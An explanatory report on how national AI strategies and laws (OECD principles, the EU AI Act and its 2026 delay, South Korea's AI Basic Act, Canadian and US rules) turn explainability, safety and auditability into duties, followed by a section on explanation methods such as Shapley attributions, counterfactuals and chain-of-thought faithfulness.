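# Explainability, safety engineering and auditable learning: how national AI strategies turn principles into requirements

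## What a national AI strategy asks for, and how AI systems learn

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence in its country. Some governments give it another title, such as "action plan" or "policy framework". Canada's 2017 plan usually counts as the first, and China and Finland published theirs the same year. Faveri and Bhasin searched 205 UN member and non-member states and found that 95 had a strategy by the end of 2025 (*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, 2026).

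Most of these plans are economic documents with an ethical component. Of the 74 English-language strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 71 support national AI research and 68 endorse the ethical use of AI, but fewer than 30 focus on legislation or regulation. Mentions of explainability and reliability rose after 2020, but each yearly group contains only 3 to 18 strategies, so the figures show only a general direction. Strategies are seldom binding by themselves, and a country whose strategy does not focus on regulation may still have binding rules from its parliament or, in Europe, from EU law. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, which tracks the spread of strategies in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), advises reading its data as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

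*Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It expects AI systems to make "consequential decisions" about people in hiring, lending, healthcare and public services, and promises a certification programme to help buyers recognise trustworthy products. Someone will have to decide what a product must do to be certified and what would count as proof.

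### Three principles and their common source

National AI strategies commonly promise that people can get an explanation of what an AI system did, that its makers engineered it for safety, and that an outsider can audit it. All three promises come from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries. Its Recommendation, last revised in May 2024, is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

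The OECD's commentary *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* defines explainability as enabling the people affected by an AI system's outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. An explanation might give the main factors in a decision, or say why two similar-looking cases ended differently. The purpose is to let people harmed by an outcome challenge it.

Safety engineering means finding hazards, designing them out or containing them, and showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, an AI system should pose no unreasonable safety risk at any point in its life, in normal use or foreseeable misuse. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

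A system is auditable if it leaves enough records, and allows enough access, for an independent examiner to reach a finding. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats the traceability of data, decisions and processes as part of auditability. The OECD principle closest to auditability is accountability, which requires traceability. The commentary on that principle, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, mentions "conducting or allowing auditing where justified".

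The OECD distinguishes traceability from explainability. Traceability concerns records, such as where data came from and how it was cleaned. A company could keep a perfect record of the data behind a system and still be unable to tell a person why the system turned them down.

### From principle to evidence

For example, a software company (the provider) might build a tool that ranks job applicants and retrain it every month on the latest hiring results. An employer (the deployer) uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. The government of the country where both operate has declared in its strategy that AI systems should be explainable. Three further steps are needed before that declaration affects a rejected applicant.

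A principle becomes a requirement when a rule gives somebody a duty. An early example is Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to the federal government's own systems since 2019. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) sorted the technical criteria in that directive and in a set of World Economic Forum procurement guidelines into groups that engineers would recognise. Two of the groups concern explanation, one of how a system works in general and the other of why it produced a single output. For the hiring tool, a duty to explain a single output might read: "The employer shall tell each rejected applicant, in plain language, the main factors that lowered their ranking." This wording is invented, but unlike the principle, it specifies who must act, who must receive something, and when.

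The duty does not specify how to find the main factors. Technical standards, documents in which experts agree on terms and methods, deal with such questions. The most direct one for explainability is TS 6254, a technical specification that two international standards bodies published jointly in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It describes approaches and methods that organisations can use to meet the explainability objectives of different audiences. The draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 has separate headings for the objectives of users, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", the people about whom a system makes a decision. It also has headings on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations, on continuous validation, and on limitations such as over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. A catalogue of methods helps the provider choose one, but it does not by itself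 settle how good an explanation must be to fulfil the employer's duty.

The last link is evidence, meaning the document, test or record that shows somebody met the duty. For the hiring tool, this could be a copy of the notice the applicant received, a test report showing that the factors in such notices affect the ranking, and a log connecting each notice to the version of the tool that produced it. The notice would prove that the applicant received an explanation, but only the test would help show whether that explanation was true.

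The promise that a system will be "explainable" narrows at each step, first to reasons for one class of people, then to the output of a chosen method, then to a file. Everyone involved can do their part correctly while the applicant learns nothing useful. Responsible Ai UK, a publicly funded research network, reports in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that organisations and governments broadly agree on the principles but have trouble putting them into daily practice, and it warns of compliance checks that amount to box-ticking. Shen and colleagues make a point that applies to the last step: "A requirement that cannot be checked will not effectively provide protection." They asked what fully qualified experts could verify, assuming enough were available, and found that even these experts could often measure something without knowing what the result implied. For example,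 engineers can measure how often the people who labelled a set of traffic images disagreed with one another, but nobody can yet say what a given level of disagreement implies for a car whose vision system learned from those images.

### Written rules and fitted behaviour

Part of this difficulty is familiar from any regulated product. The rest comes from the way most current AI systems acquire their behaviour.

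In a conventional program, a person writes the rules. To rank applicants, a programmer might write a rule that gives one point for each year of experience and three points for a professional certificate. The program applies that rule to every applicant until somebody edits it. Anyone who wants to know why one person ranked above another can read the rule and ask the programmer why a certificate is worth three points.

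Machine learning replaces the hand-written values with values fitted to data. The central object is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input (here, an application) into an output (a score). The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A very small ranking model could have just two of them, *a* and *b*:

score = *a* × years of experience + *b* × certificate (1 if the applicant has one, 0 if not)

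A training program, rather than a person, sets the values of *a* and *b*. The provider collects past applications and the rating out of ten that recruiters gave each applicant after an interview. The program starts with arbitrary values for *a* and *b*, computes a score for every past applicant, and measures the error, commonly as the average of (rating − score)². It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would reduce the error, moves the parameter a small step in that direction, and repeats the process. After many rounds the error stops falling, and the provider keeps the final values. A single calculation can find the values for a model with two parameters, but large models need the step-by-step method.

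When the trained model is in use, its parameters stay fixed and it only computes a score for each application. The OECD builds this difference between training and use into its definition of an AI system, which "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Since a 2023 revision, the definition has also noted that systems vary in their "adaptiveness after deployment". Some never change after release, some change in steps and some adjust themselves as they run. The hiring tool changes in steps, once a month.

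A single step can reverse a ranking, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that training in January gives *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 2.0. Applicant A, with six years of experience and no certificate, scores 5.4. Applicant B, with three years and a certificate, scores 4.7, so A ranks first. In February the provider adds a month of new ratings, in which recruiters happened to favour people with certificates, and retraining gives *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 3.0. A now scores 4.2 and B scores 5.1, so B ranks first. Neither applicant's qualifications have changed, and no one at the provider or the employer decided that certificates should count for more.

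The tool's rankings also affect its later training. Only people it ranks high get interviews, and only interviews produce the ratings used as the next month's training data.

### Why learning strains all three principles

A two-parameter model is still partly readable. The employer can tell applicant A that the missing certificate lowered the score by three points. If A asks why a certificate is worth three points, the employer can only say that this value fitted the ratings best. An applicant can dispute the reason someone had for writing a rule, but a fitted parameter reflects a pattern in the data, which may come from skill or from the habits of a few recruiters.

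A real tool that reads whole CVs may rest on a language model with billions of parameters, and an engineer usually cannot point to one of them as the parameter for "experience". In the American strategy, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House acknowledged that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", a passage quoted in Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025). The OECD's principle calls for the factors or logic behind an output only "where feasible and useful". Its commentary adds that requiring explainability could make some systems less accurate, because a model simple enough for people to follow may handle a complex problem less well. The feasibility qualifier does not cover the information a person needs to challenge an outcome, so an employer who cannot say how the model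 reached its ranking still owes the applicant something, though it is far from clear what.

Safety engineering faces a different problem, the lack of a specification, which is a statement of what a program should do. Testers of ordinary software compare the program's behaviour with its specification. For payroll software, they can work out the correct deduction for any salary from the tax rules, but no document contains the correct ranking of next week's applicants. The provider can hold back some past ratings from training and test how closely the model reproduces them, but those ratings are opinions, and a good match is little evidence of how well the model will rank applicants unlike any in the file. Responsible Ai UK reports that missing specifications make verification harder and that traditional testing principles fail for complex neural networks, the layered models behind most current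 AI. Testing is still useful, and Shen and colleagues list sound practice, such as testing on several independent datasets with enough hard cases in them and reporting results separately for cases like and unlike the training data. Such tests measure error rates over a sample, which gives a safety engineer weaker assurance than a proof that a machine cannot enter a dangerous state.

Retraining makes past decisions harder to audit. Suppose applicant A complains in April about a rejection in January. The employer can run A's application through the tool again, but the tool has been retrained three times since and may give a different answer for different reasons. To examine the January decision, an auditor needs the January parameters, or at least a record of what they produced. The World Economic Forum's guidelines, which Shen and colleagues quote, call for a log that covers modelling, training,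 testing and implementation. With monthly retraining, the log needs a new set of entries every month.

Changes to a system also affect the other two principles. If the hiring tool is tested for safety in January, the results apply only to its January parameters, as does any explanation of how it weighs a certificate. Rule-makers have partly addressed this. The OECD's safety principle covers the whole life of a system, and Canada's directive requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule. The schedule matters a great deal, because a thorough examination once a year would cover only one in twelve versions of the hiring tool. Responsible Ai UK finds that many organisations deploy systems with no clear plan for continuous evaluation.

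Product regulation developed around products that don't change. An inspector tests one model of lift or infusion pump, and the certificate stays accurate because the factory keeps making the same model. But a hiring tool can keep its name, its supplier and its place in the employer's software while the component that ranks candidates is replaced every month. This raises the question of whether a duty written for a fixed product can govern one that changes.

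## How governments turn principles into duties

A government needs a legal instrument to bind the provider or the employer in the hiring example. The instrument it chooses determines who must comply, from what date, and the penalty for refusing. Governments mainly use four routes. A parliament can pass a statute that covers AI across the economy. A government can write rules for the AI that its own departments use. A sector regulator, such as the authority that approves medical devices, can apply its existing law to products that contain AI. Or a government can publish voluntary guidance. Most countries combine several of these.

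### The European Union's general statute

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. These included technical robustness and safety, transparency (which covered explainability) and accountability (which covered auditability). The Commission proposed a law two years later, and the EU published the final AI Act on 12 July 2024.

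The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit, education and law enforcement. Lawyers often call these stand-alone systems. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the laws listed in Annex I. The hiring tool is high-risk because of its use, so its provider must manage risks, test and document the tool, and keep it under a quality management system. The employer, as deployer, has fewer duties. Both must comply if the tool is used in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

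A provider that breaks the high-risk rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two, and a 2026 amendment extended this lower cap to slightly larger firms. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in its group, developed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments, notes that the office can inspect companies remotely or on site and can recover its costs if it establishes a breach.

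These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of its remaining provisions since August 2026.

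Under the amended Article 111, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, the high-risk rules apply to a system sold before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states in its preamble that one lawfully sold unit is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. A provider that sells its first hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that design without meeting the high-risk requirements. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning roughly an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider that retrains its tool every month could argue that it had foreseen the retraining, so the changes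 do not trigger the high-risk rules.

### Why missing standards delayed the EU rules

The Act states most of its requirements as general aims. For example, a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". The provider of the hiring tool cannot tell from those words which errors to measure, on whose applications, or how many are too many. The EU has long left such detail to harmonised standards, and it planned to do the same for the Act.

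The European Commission asks a recognised European standards body to write a standard, and committees of experts draft it. According to the Commission's reply to the EU's Ombudsman, it then reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. From then on, a manufacturer who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law.

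The Commission asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Even the first deadline would have left providers only sixteen months to read the standards, redesign their products, test them and assemble the documents before August 2026.

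The first harmonised standard came too late for the AI Act's original timetable, under which the high-risk duties for listed uses would have begun with none in place. At the end of July 2026, CEN-CENELEC announced the standard in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. It covers quality management, the subject of Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard takes legal effect.

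Without a standard, each provider would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" meant, and might have had to redo the work once a standard appeared. Authorities in different member states could also have accepted different interpretations. The preamble of the amending Regulation cites the resulting higher costs and risk of uneven application as reasons for the delay. The lack of standards was a main cause, but the preamble adds that member states were also late in setting up the authorities meant to supervise the rules.

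EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, including documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A company can have a well-run quality system and still sell a tool that ranks people badly. Standards that deal more directly with the product, including those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, were still in development in October 2026. The preamble urges the Commission to have supporting material ready "in due time", but the new start dates stay fixed even if the remaining standards are late.

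Because the committees decide much of what the law will mean in practice, access to their work is also contested. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened a case in September 2025 on how the Commission ensures transparency in adopting AI standards. She closed it on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she still called for more openness in how the standards are made.

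### South Korea's lighter statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, before the EU's high-risk rules. People-centred AI was one of the three areas of the country's 2019 national strategy, but *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), an article in a Columbia University law review, attributes much of the statute to a contest between ministries. Its author works with the presidential council on AI strategy and advised the science ministry in 2021 against copying the EU, so this is a participant's account. According to the article, the ministry chose a law covering all sectors partly to enlarge its own authority, and won votes by combining industrial support and regulation in one bill. An early draft contained the principle "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups objected, the National Human Rights Commission recommended removing it, and parliament eventually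 did.

South Korea's AI law binds businesses that develop and provide AI and businesses that offer products or services using it. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that these two groups do not correspond to the EU's providers and deployers. A business offering "high-impact" AI, a category that includes recruitment and loan screening, must tell users in advance that the product relies on such AI. It also needs a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, and human supervision. It must keep the related documents for five years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes that AI used only for defence or national security is exempt.

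The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), several hundred times less than the EU's ceiling of €15 million. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists the only three breaches that can be fined: failing to give the advance notice, failing to appoint a local representative where a large foreign firm needs one, and disobeying a corrective order. If a business has no explanation plan, the ministry must therefore investigate and order it to correct the fault, and can fine it only if it disobeys.

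Enforcement of South Korea's AI Basic Act is mostly suspended. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's guide, describes a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines, with exceptions for serious cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, says that the ministry runs a help desk and describes its approach as "minimum regulation". The duties are law, but a business that neglected them in 2026 ran little risk of a penalty.

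It is also unclear who has to obey the Act. According to the Columbia article, the ministry's 2025 draft rules interpreted the Act as protecting, rather than binding, organisations that merely use AI. In the hiring example, the employer would then be a protected "user" and would owe the rejected applicant no duties under the Act. Moving the employer's duties to the provider does not fully solve the problem, because the provider does not run the interviews or know how much weight the employer gives to the ranking.

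A bank that builds its own loan-screening model raises a similar problem. At a seminar on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at a large Seoul firm, said the Act's wording leaves room for the bank to argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so owes the borrower no notice that AI took part in the decision (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, ZDNet Korea). Kang did not claim that this argument is right. Shin & Kim's guide treats a company that builds generative AI and provides loan screening as bound by the Act, but it also lists an exemption from the notice duty for AI used solely for a provider's internal business. At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, of the parliament's research service, discussed models that are sound when supplied but become defective through later training or an update. He thinks the law still has to settle how the developer and the operator should share responsibility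 for such models.

The government is already revising the Act. Amendments in force since 21 July 2026 deal with other matters, such as priority consideration for AI products in public purchasing and support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to the Korean newspaper Edaily's review of the Act's first six months, *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The AI action plan for 2026–2028, completed in February, instructs the ministry to repair the Act and its subordinate rules. On 6 November the presidential council decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and security, 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

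China went the other way in the same week, when its economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the ifeng news report *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). China already has binding rules for particular technologies, including measures on generative AI services offered to the public that have been in force since August 2023. The November announcement is a statement of intent and imposes no new duties on companies.

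### Canada's rules for its own departments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal departments use to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. Before using such a system, a department answers a questionnaire about its likely effects, and the answers determine the system's impact level, from one to four. Duties increase with the level, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision. The Directive carries no fine, but the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued it, can impose administrative measures on departments that don't comply.

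A private employer using the same software would have no duties under the Directive. Parliament considered a general statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025. Korea adopted the term "high-impact AI" from the bill in its own law.

Canada's national AI strategy, *AI for All*, published on 4 June 2026, does not revive a comprehensive law. Aldane (2026), in *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, describes it as a ten-year plan that emphasises public trust. Outside government, that trust will depend on existing laws and on the voluntary certification the strategy promises. For example, a company that sells hiring tools may seek certification because buyers ask for it, but can sell its tools without it.

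### The United States, from research plans to agency rules

American AI strategy began as science policy. The White House's National Research and Development Strategic Plan of October 2016 had seven priorities, including safe and secure AI. For that priority, it listed better explainability, stronger verification methods and long-term safety as problems for researchers to solve. Updates added partnerships with industry in 2019 and international cooperation in 2023, and both kept safety as a research priority. The plans guided what federal agencies funded but placed no requirements on anyone who sold or used AI.

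The US government set duties through separate orders and policies. In December 2020 an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, set principles for the government's own use of AI, including that it be understandable and traceable. The order also told agencies to list their uses of AI. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, followed with minimum practices for agency AI systems that affect rights or safety. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty for private developers.

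The duties on agencies remained in revised form. OMB memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, applies to "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. If a system does not meet them, the agency must stop using it for the high-impact purpose unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum does not cover national security systems. Its main sanction, loss of the system, is harsher than Canada's, but the official who can waive it works for the agency that wants to use the system.

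Most of the 2016 aims have not become requirements for the private sector. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes a federal research programme on interpretability (the study of how models work internally), control and robustness, along with more work on evaluating AI systems. None of these proposals requires a company to explain an output. American practice over the decade suggests that the first promises to become duties were those that agencies could meet with existing methods. The government ordered agencies to test and monitor systems and keep an inventory. Explaining what went on inside a large model depends on unfinished science, and there the government mostly paid for research.

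The White House has also tried to limit the duties that states impose. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December the president signed Executive Order 14365, which creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and seeks a federal framework that would override competing state laws.

In a June 2026 executive order, the government called for a voluntary framework under which it can examine the strongest AI models up to 30 days before release, and said it was not requiring licences. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, treats the result as licensing in practice.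 The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot readily tell what standard a model has to meet. The framework covers new models before release and would not help someone rejected by a hiring tool.

### Regulators that already supervise a product

Binding law covered some AI products before any government wrote an AI strategy. In the United States, software that helps diagnose disease can count as a medical device. Its maker usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, and the agency can seek a court order against unlawful sales. This duty applies because the software is a medical device, whether or not it uses AI. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, and has had to decide how much a maker may change an authorised device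 without seeking permission again.

A sector regulator knows its products, so it can define a dangerous error for an infusion pump far more precisely than a general statute can define one for all AI. But relying on sector regulators leaves coverage uneven. Tools that rank job applicants have no equivalent of the FDA, and in most countries discrimination and data protection law deals with them only after somebody complains.

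The EU has now moved part of its general statute, the AI Act, towards this route. The 2026 Regulation takes machinery out of the Act's ordinary high-risk regime and obliges the Commission to add corresponding AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until that law has its own standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. For several other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission may lift particular AI Act duties where the product's own law gives equivalent protection. A manufacturer would then follow one set of rules instead of two, provided the Commission judges equivalence correctly.

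### Voluntary guidance in Asia and Britain

The United Kingdom's 2021 strategy promised regulation that would favour innovation. In March 2023 a government white paper set out five principles, including safety and "appropriate transparency and explainability", and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. The principles have no statutory force, so a British regulator can fine a company for breaking data protection or financial law, but not for breaching the principles alone.

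Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, involves almost no compulsion. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and makes businesses responsible for cooperating with government policy. The government can investigate harmful uses and offer guidance, but the Act has no fines. Detailed advice on safety and transparency is in separate guidelines for business.

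India's November 2025 guidelines list "understandable by design" as a principle and recommend relying on existing law for now. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019, the year of its first national strategy, and advised that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair. In 2022 it added AI Verify, a testing kit that companies can use to check a system against such principles and show the results to customers. The kit gives companies a way to produce evidence that they follow voluntary principles, while many binding rules still have no comparable method. However, companies choose whether to run the tests and whether to disclose bad results.

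| Government | Instrument | Who is bound | Applies from | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU | AI Act, high-risk systems in products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 | As above |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or offer products using it | 22 January 2026 (fines generally deferred for at least a year) | Corrective order; up to 30 million won |
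| United States | OMB M-25-21 | Federal agencies | April 2025, with a year to adopt the minimum practices | Agency must stop using the system |
| Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | 2019 | Administrative measures |
| China | Generative AI measures | Providers of services to the public | August 2023 | Orders, suspension, fines under other laws |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Government; businesses should cooperate | September 2025 | None |
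| United Kingdom | White paper principles | Nobody directly | March 2023 | None |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Nobody | November 2025 | None |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework | Nobody | January 2019 | None |

### Whether to bind early or wait

Critics of early regulation argue that lawmakers cannot yet write good detailed rules because the technology changes faster than statutes, and that a rule covering every sector may impose the wrong requirements in many of them. The Columbia article gives the example of imposing fairness standards on systems whose main danger is physical, and safety requirements on systems that mainly affect people's rights. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, similarly criticizes Korea's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that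 Europe's law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only delayed the problem. At the Seoul seminar, Jeong asked for an assessment of the costs and effects of any new AI rule before parliament adopts it.

Supporters of binding rules reply that a principle without a duty leaves an injured person with nobody to hold to it. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups urged EU leaders in late November 2026 to back full enforcement of the AI Act. India and Britain answer that general law still applies. A British employer that rejects women because of their sex breaks equality law whether a manager or a model ranked the applicants. But applicants have to suspect that something went wrong before they can use that law. Kang made this point about borrowers, who cannot contest AI's role in a refusal if nobody tells them it had one. A duty to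 give notice is short, and a company can meet it cheaply and without any advance in the science of explanation.

The European delay is weaker evidence for waiting to legislate than it first appears. The high-risk rules stalled because companies lacked detail about how to comply, so the lack of detail was as much a problem in 2026 as the amount of law. The standards bodies were also working to a Commission request made to support the Act, and they would have had less reason to write EN 18286 without a law on the way. The episode supports the view that a legislature can decide early who owes a duty and to whom, and start the compliance period for technical requirements once there is an agreed way to check them.

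Waiting has a cost too, and in Europe it falls on people affected by systems that reach the market before the new dates.

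## Explainability: kinds of explanation and how far they can be trusted

The OECD's definition of explainability concerns the people an outcome affects. More broadly, explainability is the ability of a system, or of the people who run it, to give any audience usable reasons for an output. Policy documents often confuse it with transparency and interpretability. Transparency means disclosing facts about a system, such as who built it, what data it was trained on and whether it was used in a decision. Interpretability means that a model is simple enough for a person to read and follow.

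A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, combines more than 130 factors in a formula that its owner keeps secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, judges from the documentation that people could understand the formula if the company published it. COMPAS is therefore probably interpretable but not transparent. A language model whose developer publishes every parameter is transparent but not interpretable, because nobody can work out the reasons for its outputs by reading billions of numbers.

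Explanations of a whole model and of a single output serve different people. An applicant rejected by the hiring tool mostly needs the reasons for one low ranking, in plain words, with something to dispute or change. The recruiter using the tool needs to know when to overrule it. An engineer looking for faults needs to see patterns across many cases. Rudin describes one such fault, in which a neural network for reading X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of X-ray machine and had no medical content. An auditor needs to check whether the explanations given to others match the system's behaviour, usually by running the system on inputs the auditor chooses.

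An early official definition came from NIST, the American standards institute. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set four conditions:

- The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- The intended audience can understand them.
- The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

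Under the last condition, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. The third condition concerns faithfulness, which NIST calls "explanation accuracy" and separates from the accuracy of the decision, because a model can reach the right answer for reasons its explanation leaves out, or reach a wrong answer and explain faithfully how it got there. In 2021, researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. The conditions also conflict, because a complete account of a large model is useless to most people and a short one leaves things out.

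### Four ways to produce an explanation

The most direct method is to build a model that people can read. Rudin reproduces a five-line scorecard for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or over subtracts one, and the other three lines each add a point for a particular kind of arrest record. Somebody with no prior arrests scores 1 at age 22, a 50% risk, and −1 at age 45, an 11.9% risk. The lines that apply to a person explain that person's result.

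A learning algorithm chose those lines and points. In one common formulation, such an algorithm looks for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where size is the number of lines or rules, and λ (lambda) is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, an extra line stays in the model only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Many commercial models are too large to understand by reading them, so their providers explain them from outside. Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the input's features. LIME, a popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP, another popular method, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Both need only the model's inputs and outputs, as *Reckoning with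 the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes, so they also work on models whose internal workings are secret.

A Shapley attribution with two features can be worked out by hand. Suppose a model gives a job applicant a score of 0.9 based on her six years of experience (feature A) and her certificate (feature B). To find out what each feature contributed, the method has to remove features, commonly by replacing their values with those of a reference case, called the baseline. Here the baseline is a person with no experience and no certificate.

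| Features kept from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.6 |
| B only | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Adding A first raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 0.1. Adding A after B raises it from 0.7 to 0.9, a gain of 0.2. A's share is the average of the two gains, 0.15. The gains for B are 0.2 and 0.3, so B's share is 0.25. The two shares add up to 0.4, the difference between the applicant's 0.9 and the baseline's 0.5. With more features, the method averages over every order in which they could be added, and software usually estimates that average from a sample.

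The baseline could instead be a person who has the certificate but no experience, perhaps because most applicants for this job are certified. Swapping the applicant's certificate for the baseline's then changes nothing, so the score is 0.7 without her experience and 0.9 with it. A (her experience) therefore receives 0.2 and B (her certificate) receives 0. The certificate was the main reason for her score and now contributes nothing, although the model, the applicant and her score are the same. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same effect in neural networks. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares her with an unqualified person and the second with a typical applicant. If she receives only the numbers, she can't tell which comparison produced them.

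A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different result. Software fixes the desired result, searches for nearby inputs that lead to it, and reports the difference. After its February retraining, the invented hiring tool scored applicants at 0.7 × years of experience + 3.0 × certificate, which gave 4.2 to the applicant with six years and no certificate. If the employer interviews everyone who scores 5 or more, this applicant would have qualified with a certificate, which would have raised the score to 7.2, or with two more years of experience, which would have raised it to 5.6. Which change is smaller depends on how the designer weighs a year against a certificate, and the right answer differs from person to person, which is one of Rudin's objections to the method. Wachter and colleagues, whose work the NIST report discusses, are among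 the defenders who consider counterfactuals sufficient. Counterfactuals also let a company keep the workings of its model secret. Like any explanation of the hiring tool, they hold only until the next retraining.

The newest method is reasoning text, also known as chain of thought, in which a language model writes out steps before its answer. The model produces text one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on everything before it, so the written steps can influence the answer. Everything else in the prompt can influence it too, and the steps don't necessarily mention every influence. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into the written steps, or paraphrased the steps, and checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended heavily on the steps in some tasks and very little in others.

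### The argument for requiring explanations

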